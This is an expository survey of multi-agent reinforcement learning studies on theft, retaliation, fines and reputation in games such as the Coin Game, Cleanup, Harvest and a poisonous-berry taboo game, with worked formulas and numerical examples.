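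The agent judges its partner by rewards and not by actions, which matters because a partner may take a different route to its own coin without harming anybody. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter agent that turned greedy forever as soon as its partner's action differed from the cooperative policy, even if the difference was harmless. Two of these strict agents earned 2 points each, the same as two greedy ones.

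In another experiment, one player kept a fixed policy while the other learned from scratch to maximise its own reward. The learner became greedy whether the fixed player was restrained or greedy. When the fixed player used amTFT, the learner became restrained and both players earned more. A selfish learner can therefore learn restraint in this game if its partner makes it unprofitable to take the partner's coins.

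However, the method requires the agent to know both players' rewards during training and to have a simulator while it plays. A learned estimate could replace the simulations, but this was less efficient. The estimate had to be accurate for thefts, which cooperative agents never commit, so it needed extra training on games with greedy and random moves.

### Learners that anticipate the other's learning

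Another approach is to change the learning rule. A standard learner, as explained above, ignores any benefit from changing what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a rule, LOLA, that includes this benefit. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two agents' policies, a LOLA agent adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

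where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that agent 2 would take next if it were an ordinary selfish learner. This step depends on $\theta_1$. If blue retaliates after thefts, theft earns red less, and red's next step is towards restraint. LOLA's rule counts that step as a benefit of retaliating.

In the Coin Game, pairs of ordinary learners collected coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. If each agent collects half the coins and a share $p$ of those are its own colour, each earns $0.5 - 2 \times 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.5$ points per coin. A share of 80 percent gives 0.3, compared with 0 for indiscriminate collecting and 0.5 for taking only one's own coins. These LOLA agents had access to each other's policy parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60 percent, or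 0.1 points per coin.

These numbers may be unreliable. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that the original code had bugs that make the results irreproducible. One bug gave the red agent every tie, so contested coins were not split evenly. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Tang, Kong and colleagues reran LOLA on a 5×5 board. It reduced theft but didn't eliminate it, and a method that adds fines to the game did much better.

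LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) examines why LOLA agents cooperate at all, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that anticipates learning first learns to extort an ordinary learner, making it cooperate while cooperating less itself. When two extorting agents meet, each does better by cooperating more, and they end up cooperating fully. LOLA combines the pressure to extort with the pressure to cooperate, as long as it looks only a few learning steps ahead. When it looks many steps ahead, each agent keeps trying to extort the other, and both earn little.

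Meulemans and colleagues then developed a method that needs no access to the other agent's parameters. Instead, the agent sees a long history of games in which it can observe its partner learning. Agents trained with a mixture of ordinary learners and agents of their own kind learned to cooperate with each other. Without the ordinary learners, they remained stuck in mutual defection, because no agent in the group visibly learned during those histories. The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of Cleanup with a timeout beam, but not on the Coin Game. In Cleanup, too, the agents shared the cleaning more equally and hit each other with the beam less than agents trained by earlier methods.

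#### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a simpler formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average prospects in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$ is positive. Advantage alignment replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

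The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage at this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term.

Suppose stealing a coin has an advantage of 1 for the thief and −2 for the victim, and that $\beta\gamma = 0.5$. If the thief's past advantages add up to 2, the formula gives $1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times (-2) = -1$, and stealing becomes less likely. If they add up to −2, perhaps because the other agent has been stealing, the formula gives $1 + 0.5 \times (-2) \times (-2) = 3$, and stealing becomes more likely. The rule therefore produces something like tit-for-tat, which is what the agents learned in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's update contains a term of the same kind.

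The Coin Game in the advantage-alignment experiments has a 3×3 board and a stated penalty of 3 points instead of 2. With that penalty, two greedy players earn −0.25 per coin each and would do better to stand still, so scores from this version aren't comparable with those from the original. Ten trained copies of each method played ten copies of every other method, with 50 games of 16 steps per pair. The advantage-alignment agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors didn't exploit them.

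They also tested the method in a seven-player orchard game like Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that over-harvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit the others scores 1, the best of ten trained agents averaged 1.63, and no competing method averaged above 0.94. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method to train language models to be cooperative but hard to exploit in social dilemmas.

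### Takings whose cost comes later

In the Coin Game, the victim loses points as soon as the coin is taken. In other games, an agent can take something that its owner would not have used until later. Hughes and colleagues built three small games of this kind, modelled on laboratory experiments in which people divide money. In these games, two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

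- **Take apples.** The left room has twice as many apples as the right. The right agent's button removes all the apples that the left agent hasn't yet collected.
- **Give apples.** The left room again has twice as many. The left agent's button adds apples to the right room and leaves its own supply unchanged.
- **Dictate apples.** All the apples start in the left room. The left agent's button moves those it hasn't eaten to the right room.

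Pressing a button does not change any agent's reward on that step. Suppose the left agent in Take apples still has ten apples and would have eaten one every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing them lowers its discounted return by about 9 points, and the whole loss is in the delayed term.

Selfish agents didn't use the button in any of the three games. Agents with a pseudoreward that penalised them for earning less than the other agent pressed it in Take apples, though this gained them no apples. Agents penalised for earning *more* than the other agent pressed it in Give apples and Dictate apples, although in Dictate apples this could only reduce their own supply. Pressing the button in Take apples is not a sanction under the definition used here, because the left agent's larger supply came from the designer, not from anything the agent did.

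Selfish agents take coins but leave apples alone, and the thief's gain is enough to explain the difference. A stolen coin gives the thief 1 point, whereas removed apples disappear and give nobody any points. The difference therefore does not show that agents act on whether the victim's loss is immediate, as with coins, or delayed, as with apples.

#### Theft that the owner allows

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which taking does benefit the taker, but the loss reduces the owner's reward only later. Four selfish agents gather fruits on the left side of a grid and greens on the right. At each step, each agent eats 0.1 units of whatever it carries. Eating one kind of food earns 0.1 points and eating both together earns 1. At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step in the dark,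 so they gather around a campfire. They can drop half a unit of food and pick up whatever lies on their cell. The game has no actions for trading, stealing or punishing.

The agents waited by the fire for about 55,000 training iterations before they began to trade. In four of five training runs, they split into two pairs, each with one agent who had fruits and one who had greens. Each partner dropped half a unit on its own cell, then the two swapped places and picked up each other's food.

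An agent can cheat by grabbing its partner's food without leaving any. The victim loses half a unit of food, but its reward doesn't fall until its supply runs out, five steps earlier than it otherwise would. It then loses only about 0.5 points in total, whereas a completed trade gains it about 4.5. The agents nevertheless learned to guard against cheating. Garbus and Pollack took control of each agent in turn and tried to cheat its partner, and in every pair the partner took its food back in time. They suggest that this defence is worth learning because it gives the other agent an incentive to offer something in return. The agents guarded much less well against outsiders, who stole food from seven of the eight pairs.

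The fifth run developed differently. One agent gathered both kinds of food and had little need to trade. Two others, blue and orange, shared a fruit patch, and the pink agent had a patch of greens to itself. At the campfire, pink dropped some of its greens for orange and then traded with blue while orange went to collect them. When Garbus and Pollack controlled pink and stopped it from dropping the greens, orange moved into the cells that blue and pink needed for their trade and tried to take the food they put down.

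Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, a hypothesis that animals and early humans let others take their food when they would lose more by defending it than by giving it up. Here, if pink refused to give up the greens, it would lose a trade worth much more. The same behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal amounts of the two foods, but the researchers tested what happens without the payment only in the first run where it appeared.

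Trade depended on the campfire. When the maximum penalty for darkness was 3 points instead of 10, agents gathered both foods themselves and traded less. When there was no penalty, some agents gave away surplus food but hardly any gave food back. Without trade, orange would have had nothing to disrupt, and pink would have had no reason to pay it.

### Does it matter that the loss is immediate?

The Coin Game would still be a dilemma if the victim lost its 2 points $d$ steps after the theft. Discounted back to the moment of the theft, the loss would be $2\gamma^d$, so the payoffs would be those of a Coin Game with a smaller $x$. At a discount factor of 0.98, a delay of 20 steps reduces $x$ from 2 to 1.34, and the dilemma remains because $x$ is still above 0. Deterrence is more sensitive to delay. By the earlier estimate, permanent retaliation is too weak once $x$ falls below about 1.2, which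 would take a delay of about 26 steps.

Delaying the other agent's loss shouldn't change how often ordinary learners take its coins, because their updates exclude that loss whenever it occurs. amTFT would need longer simulations if the loss were delayed, because the agent has to work out how much its retaliation will reduce its partner's reward.

Advantage alignment may benefit more from immediate losses. It needs the other agent's advantage $A^2_t$, and in the Coin Game the 2 or 3 points are part of that agent's reward on the same step, so $A^2_t$ will usually reflect the harm of theft even if future rewards are poorly estimated. In an orchard, the harm from eating the last apple enters $A^2_t$ only through the estimate of future rewards. The good results in the seven-player orchard show that the method can work with delayed harm, but not whether it learns more slowly or needs more data.

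None of these studies varies only the timing of the loss. The Coin Game, Take apples and the campfire game differ in what the taker gains, how many agents play and what the victim can do about the loss. The closest test is the delayed pseudoreward of Hughes and colleagues, described earlier, but it was not a harm that one agent did to another.

A direct and fairly simple test would be to delay the loss in the Coin Game by 20 steps and raise it from 2 points to 3. At a discount factor of 0.98, the loss's discounted value would be almost unchanged, except for thefts near the end of a game. If agents then learned to steal more or less often than in the original game, the cause would be the timing of the loss rather than its size.

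## Cleanup and Harvest: a beam that fines its target

Hughes and colleagues had groups of five agents play two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which every agent carries a beam that fines whoever it hits. The beam's only use is to lower another agent's reward, whereas the 2-point loss in the Coin Game is a side effect of picking up a coin. Cleanup and Harvest would be social dilemmas even without the beam, because selfish behaviour in them does harm later through its effect on the state of the world.

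### Two dilemmas that work by delay

In Harvest, the chance that a new apple grows on an empty cell depends on how many apples lie within two moves of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. When an empty cell has three apples around it, an agent that eats one of them gains a point immediately but lengthens the wait for a new apple on that cell from 20 steps to 50. The apples start out in loosely connected patches, so a careful group picks from the dense patches and leaves the apples that link patches together.

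In Cleanup, apples are also worth 1 point each. They grow in a field, but waste in a river elsewhere on the map slows their growth and eventually stops it. On each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Agents have a second beam that removes waste, but they can't pick apples while they're at the river. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until an agent cleans the river.

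The appendix of Hughes and colleagues gives the chance of an apple as 0.125 times the river's saturation with waste. Apples would then grow faster in a dirtier river, which contradicts the paper's own description. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, print a rule that fits the description. If $F$ is the fraction of the river that waste covers, the chance in their experiments with agents is

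$$0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F}{0.32},$$

and zero once $F$ reaches 0.32. A clean river gives 0.03 per step, and a river with 16 percent waste gives half of that.

McKee and colleagues also had people play Cleanup in groups of five, and counted a player as a cooperator if they cleaned on at least 76 of the episode's 2,000 steps. When all five cooperated, each collected 372 apples on average. A player who defected while the other four cooperated collected 466. When nobody cooperated, each collected 110, but a lone cooperator collected 150. The temptation to exploit others is therefore present and the fear of cooperating alone is absent, as in Chicken. Somebody has a reason to clean, and each player would rather it were somebody else. (These are averages over groups as they happened to play, so part of the difference may come from how skilled the players in each group were.)

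The benefit of cleaning is a delayed effect too, since nobody gains a point until apples grow.

### What a hit costs the user and the group

A hit from the fining beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the user, while a miss takes none. No agent receives the 50 points, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two games but say that an agent loses 1 point for firing the beam. If that applies to misses too, an agent that hits with one shot in ten loses 10 points per hit. Under the rule of Hughes and colleagues, it loses 1 point per hit regardless of its accuracy.

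Unlike a timeout, a fine leaves the target in the orchard, where it can eat the next apple. The agent that fires the beam therefore benefits only if the target changes its behaviour, either by leaving the patch when it sees the beam or by learning over many episodes to keep away.

A selfish agent has reason to fire if it expects to recover more than 1 point, but the group benefits only if its members together recover more than 51. Suppose a hit drives the target off a patch, which then yields 20 extra apples that the five agents share equally. The user gets 4 of them and gains 3 points after subtracting the 1 it loses by firing, while the group as a whole loses 31. With equal shares, firing benefits the user but leaves the group worse off whenever the patch yields between 5 and 51 extra apples.

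Agents can also use the beam too little. Suppose a hit would save 100 apples in a distant corner, of which the user would eat only half an apple on average. The user would lose half a point by firing, even though the group would gain 49 points. Agents also have less reason to fire when they can leave the punishing to others (second-order free-riding) or when the benefits would come only after the episode ends.

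### A pseudoreward for unequal earnings

Hughes and colleagues gave some of their agents a reason to care about the others' earnings. They started from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. The model compares payoffs in a game that people play once. In a grid world, one agent may eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 43, and a comparison of their rewards at either step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

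$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number that the designer chooses to set how fast old rewards fade. Every agent can see every other agent's smoothed reward $e$. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha B_i^t - \beta L_i^t,$$

where $B_i^t$ measures how far it is behind the other agents and $L_i^t$ how far it is ahead of them, each averaged over all the others:

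$$B_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\max(0,\, e_k^t - e_i^t), \qquad L_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\max(0,\, e_i^t - e_k^t).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises the agent for being behind, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues print the $\beta$ term with the other agent's index on both smoothed rewards, so the agent's own smoothed reward is missing from it. The version above follows *Fairness over Equality*.

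The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. At these values, an agent whose smoothed reward is 4 below everybody else's loses 20 points per step, and one whose smoothed reward is 4 above everybody else's loses 0.2.

A behind-averse agent, one with only the $\alpha$ penalty, has an immediate reason to use the beam. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, an agent's smoothed reward settles at 20 times its average reward per step. Suppose a heavy harvester collects 0.35 apples per step, our agent 0.15, and the other three 0.1 each. Their smoothed rewards are then 7, 3 and 2. Our agent is 4 behind one of the four other agents, so it loses $5 \times 4/4 = 5$ points per step. If it hits the heavy harvester, that agent's smoothed reward drops to $-43$ and its own drops to 2, level with the other three, so the penalty disappears on the same step. Our agent loses 1 point by firing but avoids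 the 5-point penalty, and the heavy harvester stays behind it for about 49 steps.

The pseudoreward makes the beam attractive even if the target never learns from the fine and the orchard doesn't benefit. This avoids the problem that the real benefit comes late or goes to other agents. It also leads agents to aim the beam at whoever has recently earned the most. In Harvest that is often the agent that over-harvests, though the formula has no term for harvesting.

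### What the groups of five learned

All the agents learned with A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of each state's value, using 24 parallel copies of the game. Hughes and colleagues used selfish A3C agents as their baseline. These agents also had the fining beam but failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game, so giving selfish learners a way to punish was not enough.

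The two kinds of aversion helped in different games.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to being ahead | large improvement | small improvement |
| Averse to being behind | no improvement | large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, groups of five ahead-averse agents found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead quickly learns by trial and error that it can shrink its penalty by cleaning the river, because cleaning takes it away from the apples and makes more of them grow for the others.

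Fines work much better for teaching cooperation in Harvest than in Cleanup. A fine lowers the value of whatever the target was doing, which in Cleanup was probably picking apples. The target may then try something else, but the fine doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive than standing still or hiding. In Harvest, an agent cooperates by not eating apples, so standing still or going elsewhere is what the group needs.

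Ahead-averse agents did less well in Harvest because the penalty for being ahead doesn't reliably track overharvesting. Which agent is ahead depends on where the apples are at the moment, so an agent in a rich patch may be ahead even when it harvests sensibly.

The two aversions also differ in how many agents must have them to be effective. A single behind-averse agent can fine its neighbours whether or not they share its aversion. An ahead-averse agent restrains only itself, so selfish neighbours can benefit from its cleaning without doing any. Hughes and colleagues describe ahead-averse agents as quite exploitable, and needed them to make up a large share of the group.

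The researchers then delayed the pseudoreward, and its benefit disappeared. In Cleanup they measured the collective return of ahead-averse agents, and in Harvest the number of apples that groups with behind-averse agents ate. They conclude that the pseudoreward works as an early warning. Defectors pull ahead within a few steps, long before the shortage, so a penalty based on earnings arrives while the agent can still connect it with its actions.

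In Harvest, the delay could do damage in at least two ways. The policing agent might fire too late, so that its fines hit harvesters when they are doing something harmless. Or it might never learn to police, because the benefit of a hit also arrives late. In the example above, a hit saved 5 points on the same step, and a delay would remove this immediate reward for firing. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and only the first would be evidence about how well targets learn from fines.

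### Points or apples

A group's collective return is the sum of all rewards, including fines and the cost of imposing them. Its environment return in these games is simply the number of apples eaten. If $A$ is the number of apples and $H$ the number of hits, the collective return is

$$A - 51H.$$

Hughes and colleagues plot both measures for Harvest. Comparing them shows that behind-averse agents kept the orchard alive but lost "huge amounts of collective resource" to fines. Ahead-averse agents in Cleanup had no such losses.

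Which group does better can depend on whether we count apples or points. Suppose a selfish group eats 300 apples before its orchard is bare and fines nobody, while a policed group eats 600 apples and lands eight hits. The policed group eats twice as many apples but earns only $600 - 408 = 192$ points, compared with the selfish group's 300. Each hit removes 51 points in total, so six hits are enough to cancel a gain of 300 apples.

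Apples eaten show whether the group has solved the problem of the commons, and points show whether the agents ended up better off, so the choice of measure depends on the question. The gap between the two shows how much punishment is still going on. If the threat of a fine works perfectly, nobody gives the others a reason to fire, so no points are lost to punishment and the two measures agree. A gap that persists late in training suggests that the targets haven't learned much from the fines, or that agents fire for reasons unrelated to the targets' conduct. Neither measure includes the pseudorewards, so an agent's penalty for being behind doesn't lower either of them, even when it is large.

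McKee and colleagues used apples rather than points to check that Cleanup is a social dilemma for people, because punishment lowers free riders' points. If a group fines defectors often enough, defecting no longer earns more points than cooperating, and a diagram drawn in points might show no dilemma. Apple counts exclude the fines, so they still show the temptation to defect that the fines are meant to counter.

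Fines can also push a common measure of equality below its intended range of 0 to 1. Hughes and colleagues define the measure as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Suppose five agents collect 60 apples each, and four of them each hit the fifth once with the beam. The four end with 59 points each and the fifth with $-140$. The formula then gives $-0.66$, because it divides by the total reward, which the fines have reduced to 96.

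A high collective return can be misleading even without fines. Jaques and colleagues excluded from their results runs of Harvest in which one agent failed to learn and ate nothing. The group's total in these runs was very high because the orchard had one fewer harvester to support. They also trained agents on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's. This raised the total in Cleanup, but in every solution with a collective return above 20, at least one agent earned 0 or less. The agents at the river went without apples, which counts as a success if the designer rewards the total.

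### How fines move the lines of a Schelling diagram

In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues use a simplified Schelling diagram to explain why the two kinds of aversion work. It covers only the first few steps, before the orchard or the river has had time to change. A cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns a larger amount, $d$, whatever the others do, so both lines in the diagram are flat. The appendix swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but here $\alpha$ still refers to being behind and $\beta$ to being ahead.

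Let $y$ be the share of the group that cooperates. In a large group, a defector is ahead of the average by $(d-c)y$, so the penalty for being ahead lowers its payoff to

$$d - \beta(d-c)y.$$

The cooperator's payoff stays at $c$, and cooperation is better once $y$ exceeds $1/\beta$. Universal cooperation can then be stable, but so can universal defection, because a defector among defectors isn't ahead of anyone. This fits the finding that ahead-averse agents need others like them. The appendix argues that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup, which gets cooperation started, but not in Harvest.

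With $\beta = 0.05$, however, $1/\beta$ is 20, and no share of the group can reach that. Smoothing solves this because, when one agent steadily earns more per step than another, the gap between their smoothed rewards grows to $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ times the gap per step. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.97, the factor is about 33, and $\beta$ acts like a coefficient of 1.67. Cooperation is then worthwhile once more than 60 percent of the group cooperates. The pseudoreward favors cooperation only because of this build-up, so a designer who makes old rewards fade faster also has to raise $\beta$.

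For behind-averse agents, the diagram has to include fines. Cooperators are behind the average by $(d-c)(1-y)$, and the appendix assumes that everybody's losses are proportional to this gap, with a factor $\alpha_C$ for cooperators and a larger factor $\alpha_D$ for defectors:

$$\text{cooperator: } c - \alpha_C(d-c)(1-y) \qquad \text{defector: } d - \alpha_D(d-c)(1-y)$$

The table shows the two lines for $c = 1$, $d = 2$, $\alpha_C = 1$ and $\alpha_D = 3$.

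| Share cooperating ($y$) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Defector | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |

Agents do better by cooperating when few others cooperate, and by defecting when many do. The group settles where the two choices are equally good, with half the agents cooperating. Punishment fades as the cooperators catch up with the defectors, so in this model it never eliminates defection.

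The result depends entirely on defectors taking more of the fines. If $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_D$ are equal, both lines drop by the same amount and defecting still earns more everywhere. The appendix requires only that $\alpha_D$ be larger, but the lines cross at $y = 1 - 1/(\alpha_D - \alpha_C)$, which is above zero only if the two factors differ by more than 1. If defecting brings 0.2 more apples per step, the beam has to hit defectors at least one more time every 250 steps than it hits cooperators to cancel that advantage.

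Hughes and colleagues argue for the assumption but don't measure it. In Harvest, an agent that keeps away from a policed patch avoids fines and lets the patch recover, so staying safe and cooperating may be the same behaviour. Policing agents may also refrain from hitting each other to avoid retaliation. The first reason is more convincing, and it doesn't require the policing agent to recognise defectors, because a beam that sweeps an apple patch at random will mostly hit agents that have come to eat.

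Strangely, the left edge of the table shows the heaviest fines when nobody cooperates, even though the cooperators' shortfall is supposed to motivate the fines. In the first section's example, only cooperators imposed fines, so everybody defecting remained an equilibrium because nobody was there to impose them. According to the appendix, policing has to emerge first, and it may do so where agents learn to defect early, as in Harvest. In a group of five, one agent that polices consistently may well be enough, as the experiment found. Under the formula for a large group, all the fines come from that one agent.

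### Comparing cleaning instead of earnings

The pseudoreward of McKee and colleagues has the same shape but compares how much agents clean. They treat an agent's record of cleaning as its reputation. Each agent has a running score $c_{\text{self}}$, which fades by 3 percent per step and rises by 1 whenever the agent cleans, and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average score as far as the agent can see it. The pseudoreward is

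$$-\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0),$$

with $\alpha$ between 2.4 and 3.0 and $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20. The large coefficient now penalises an agent for cleaning less than the others. Such an agent is usually *ahead* in apples, so the weights lean the opposite way from those in the inequity model.

Hitting a rival with the fining beam immediately lowers the rival's reward, which reduces the penalty on an agent that dislikes earning less than others. A hit doesn't change any agent's record of cleaning, so it doesn't reduce the penalty on an agent that cares about reputation. That agent can escape its penalty by cleaning more, so the pseudoreward directly encourages cleaning, which fines in Cleanup fail to teach.

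McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in each of two conditions and then tested them in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, an agent saw how much every member of its group had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, it saw this only for agents within nine cells. They also recruited 120 people, who played in both conditions. Players had distinct colours and could see everyone's contributions in the identifiable condition, and had identical avatars in the anonymous one. As usual, agents lost 1 reward for firing the beam and 50 for being hit by it, while people gave up 4 points to take 40 from another player.

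| Group average per episode | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The agents' returns aren't comparable with the people's, because the people's episodes were twice as long and their apples grew faster. But both agents and people cleaned more and earned more when players could identify each other. They also took turns in the river more, instead of each keeping to a stretch of it. McKee and colleagues estimate that turn-taking accounts for about 124 points of the agents' 265-point improvement and 71 of the people's 245. These estimates are based on correlations, and a group that cooperates well for some other reason might also take turns.

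The match is fairly good evidence that a concern for reputation could produce people's behavior. It is weaker evidence that this formula describes people, because the researchers built the concern into the agents but did not control people's motives. In a questionnaire, people did report worrying more about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable condition (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8).

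Reputation also differs from inequity aversion in that an agent needs to know which actions count as contributions, rather than what the others earn. In Cleanup, the designer provides this information by counting steps spent cleaning. Contributions would be harder to define in Harvest, where they consist of leaving apples uneaten.

### Agents that earn different amounts for the same behaviour

In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, every agent earned 1 point per apple, so an agent that was ahead had usually eaten more. *Fairness over Equality* uses a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and five earn 1.5. Two agents that behave identically can therefore earn different rewards, and the pseudoreward penalizes the difference.

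With the smoothing from the earlier example, a low earner and a high earner that each collect 0.2 apples per step have smoothed rewards of 2 and 6. If $\alpha$ is 5, each low earner loses about 11 points per step because it is behind the five high earners, while it earns 0.1 from its apples. In the experiment, low earners under inequity aversion stopped moving altogether, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. The orchard looked well managed because half the harvesters had stopped collecting.

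A related pseudoreward, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own earnings and the others' average departs from a target. When the target was equality, low and high earners fired equally often, but high earners spent more time out of play, apparently because low earners chose to fire at them. If so, the low earners were punishing success rather than over-harvesting.

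The beam in these experiments imposed a 25-step timeout, so applying the result to fines is an inference. A fine would probably make the problem worse. During a timeout, the high earner's smoothed reward decays from 6 and takes 22 steps to fall below the low earner's 2. A fine of 50 would push it below 2 on the same step, so the low earner would be rewarded sooner for firing at a neighbour that had done nothing wrong.

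*Fairness over Equality* makes three changes. It compares agents' smoothed rewards after rescaling each from 0 to 1, between that agent's lowest and highest values so far. It lets the designer give a heavier pseudoreward to agents whose actions have larger effects. And instead of assuming that all agents see each other's earnings, it uses local estimates, which agents update when they see each other and pass on when they meet. With all three changes, both kinds of agent harvested actively, fired less and left the orchard in better condition, and the high earners no longer spent more time out of play.

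In another version, half the agents had a wider beam and all earned the same per apple. Ordinary inequity aversion improved the group's returns over those of selfish agents but widened the gap between the two halves, while the modified form of inequity aversion closed that gap.

A 50-point fine might distort the rescaling. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 6, so that a value of 3 counts as 0.5. If one hit takes the smoothed reward from 6 to $-44$, the range becomes $-44$ to 6, and the same value of 3 counts as 0.94. A single fine would therefore make the agent seem to be doing almost as well as it could, which would give other agents a reason to fine it again.

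## Forbidden berries: punishment that arrives before the harm

Hughes and colleagues found that a penalty stopped helping once they delayed it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a game in which the harm is delayed instead. Agents forage for berries, and one kind is poisonous. The poison takes effect only 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and other agents can fine the eater well before then.

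The poison harms only the agent that eats it, and berries grow back so fast that agents hardly compete for them, so the game is not a social dilemma. A fine here penalises the offender early for something that would hurt it anyway, whereas a fine in Harvest can protect the offender's neighbours.

### The rules of the game

Eight agents play on a small grid for 1,000 steps. Berries come in 24 colours, and eating one gives an agent 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats gives it 1 point instead of 4. Nothing on the screen shows that an agent is poisoned.

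Each agent also has a punishing beam. A hit takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Some versions of the game make berries of certain colours taboo. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it can't. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and gives the user 35 points, a net gain of 15 after the 20 the user loses for the hit.

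| Target of the hit | User | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

An agent loses 20 points by firing the beam, and hitting a marked agent in effect transfers 35 points from the target to the agent that fired. The group therefore loses points overall, even when the beam hits an actual offender.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

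- **No rule.** No berry is taboo, so nobody is ever marked and punishing never pays.
- **Important rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry.

The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). In the berry game it means a rule with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The agents cannot tell which taboo is silly, because breaking either one leads to the same mark and the same fine.

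### How often does the fine have to arrive?

A taboo berry pays 4 points. If $p$ is the chance that another agent then hits the eater, the expected fine is $35p$, and the berry stops paying when

$$p > \frac{4}{35} \approx 0.114.$$

One hit for every eight forbidden berries is therefore enough.

This calculation ignores the poison and assumes that the hit comes at once and that the agent would otherwise have eaten nothing. If the hit comes 20 steps later, discounting at 0.99 per step raises the threshold to about 14 percent. The assumption about food matters more, because another berry is usually close by. Suppose an agent eats 0.2 berries per step and needs two extra steps to go around the taboo berry. It loses only 1.6 points by obeying, so the threshold falls below 5 percent. For an agent that is already poisoned, the berry is worth only 1 point, so the threshold is about 3 percent.

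The chance $p$ applies to each berry, not to each mark. An agent that eats three taboo berries before anybody hits it is punished only once, so it gains 12 points and loses 35. It still ends up worse off, but slow punishers weaken the rule even if they eventually catch every offender.

### How much does the poison cost?

Let $g$ be the number of berries that an agent eats per step. Once the poison takes effect, the agent loses 3 points on each berry. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is the value that Köster and colleagues used, the loss at the moment of eating the pink berry is

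$$3g\left(\gamma^{100} + \gamma^{101} + \ldots\right) = 3g\,\frac{\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma} \approx 110\,g.$$

At 0.2 berries per step, the harm comes to 22 points of lost reward, more than five times the reward for eating the pink berry. A fine would reduce reward by the same amount on average if it followed 63 percent of pink berries eaten. An agent that eats more often than about once every 27 steps gets more reward by avoiding pink berries. The harm is therefore large enough to matter to a selfish agent, even after discounting.

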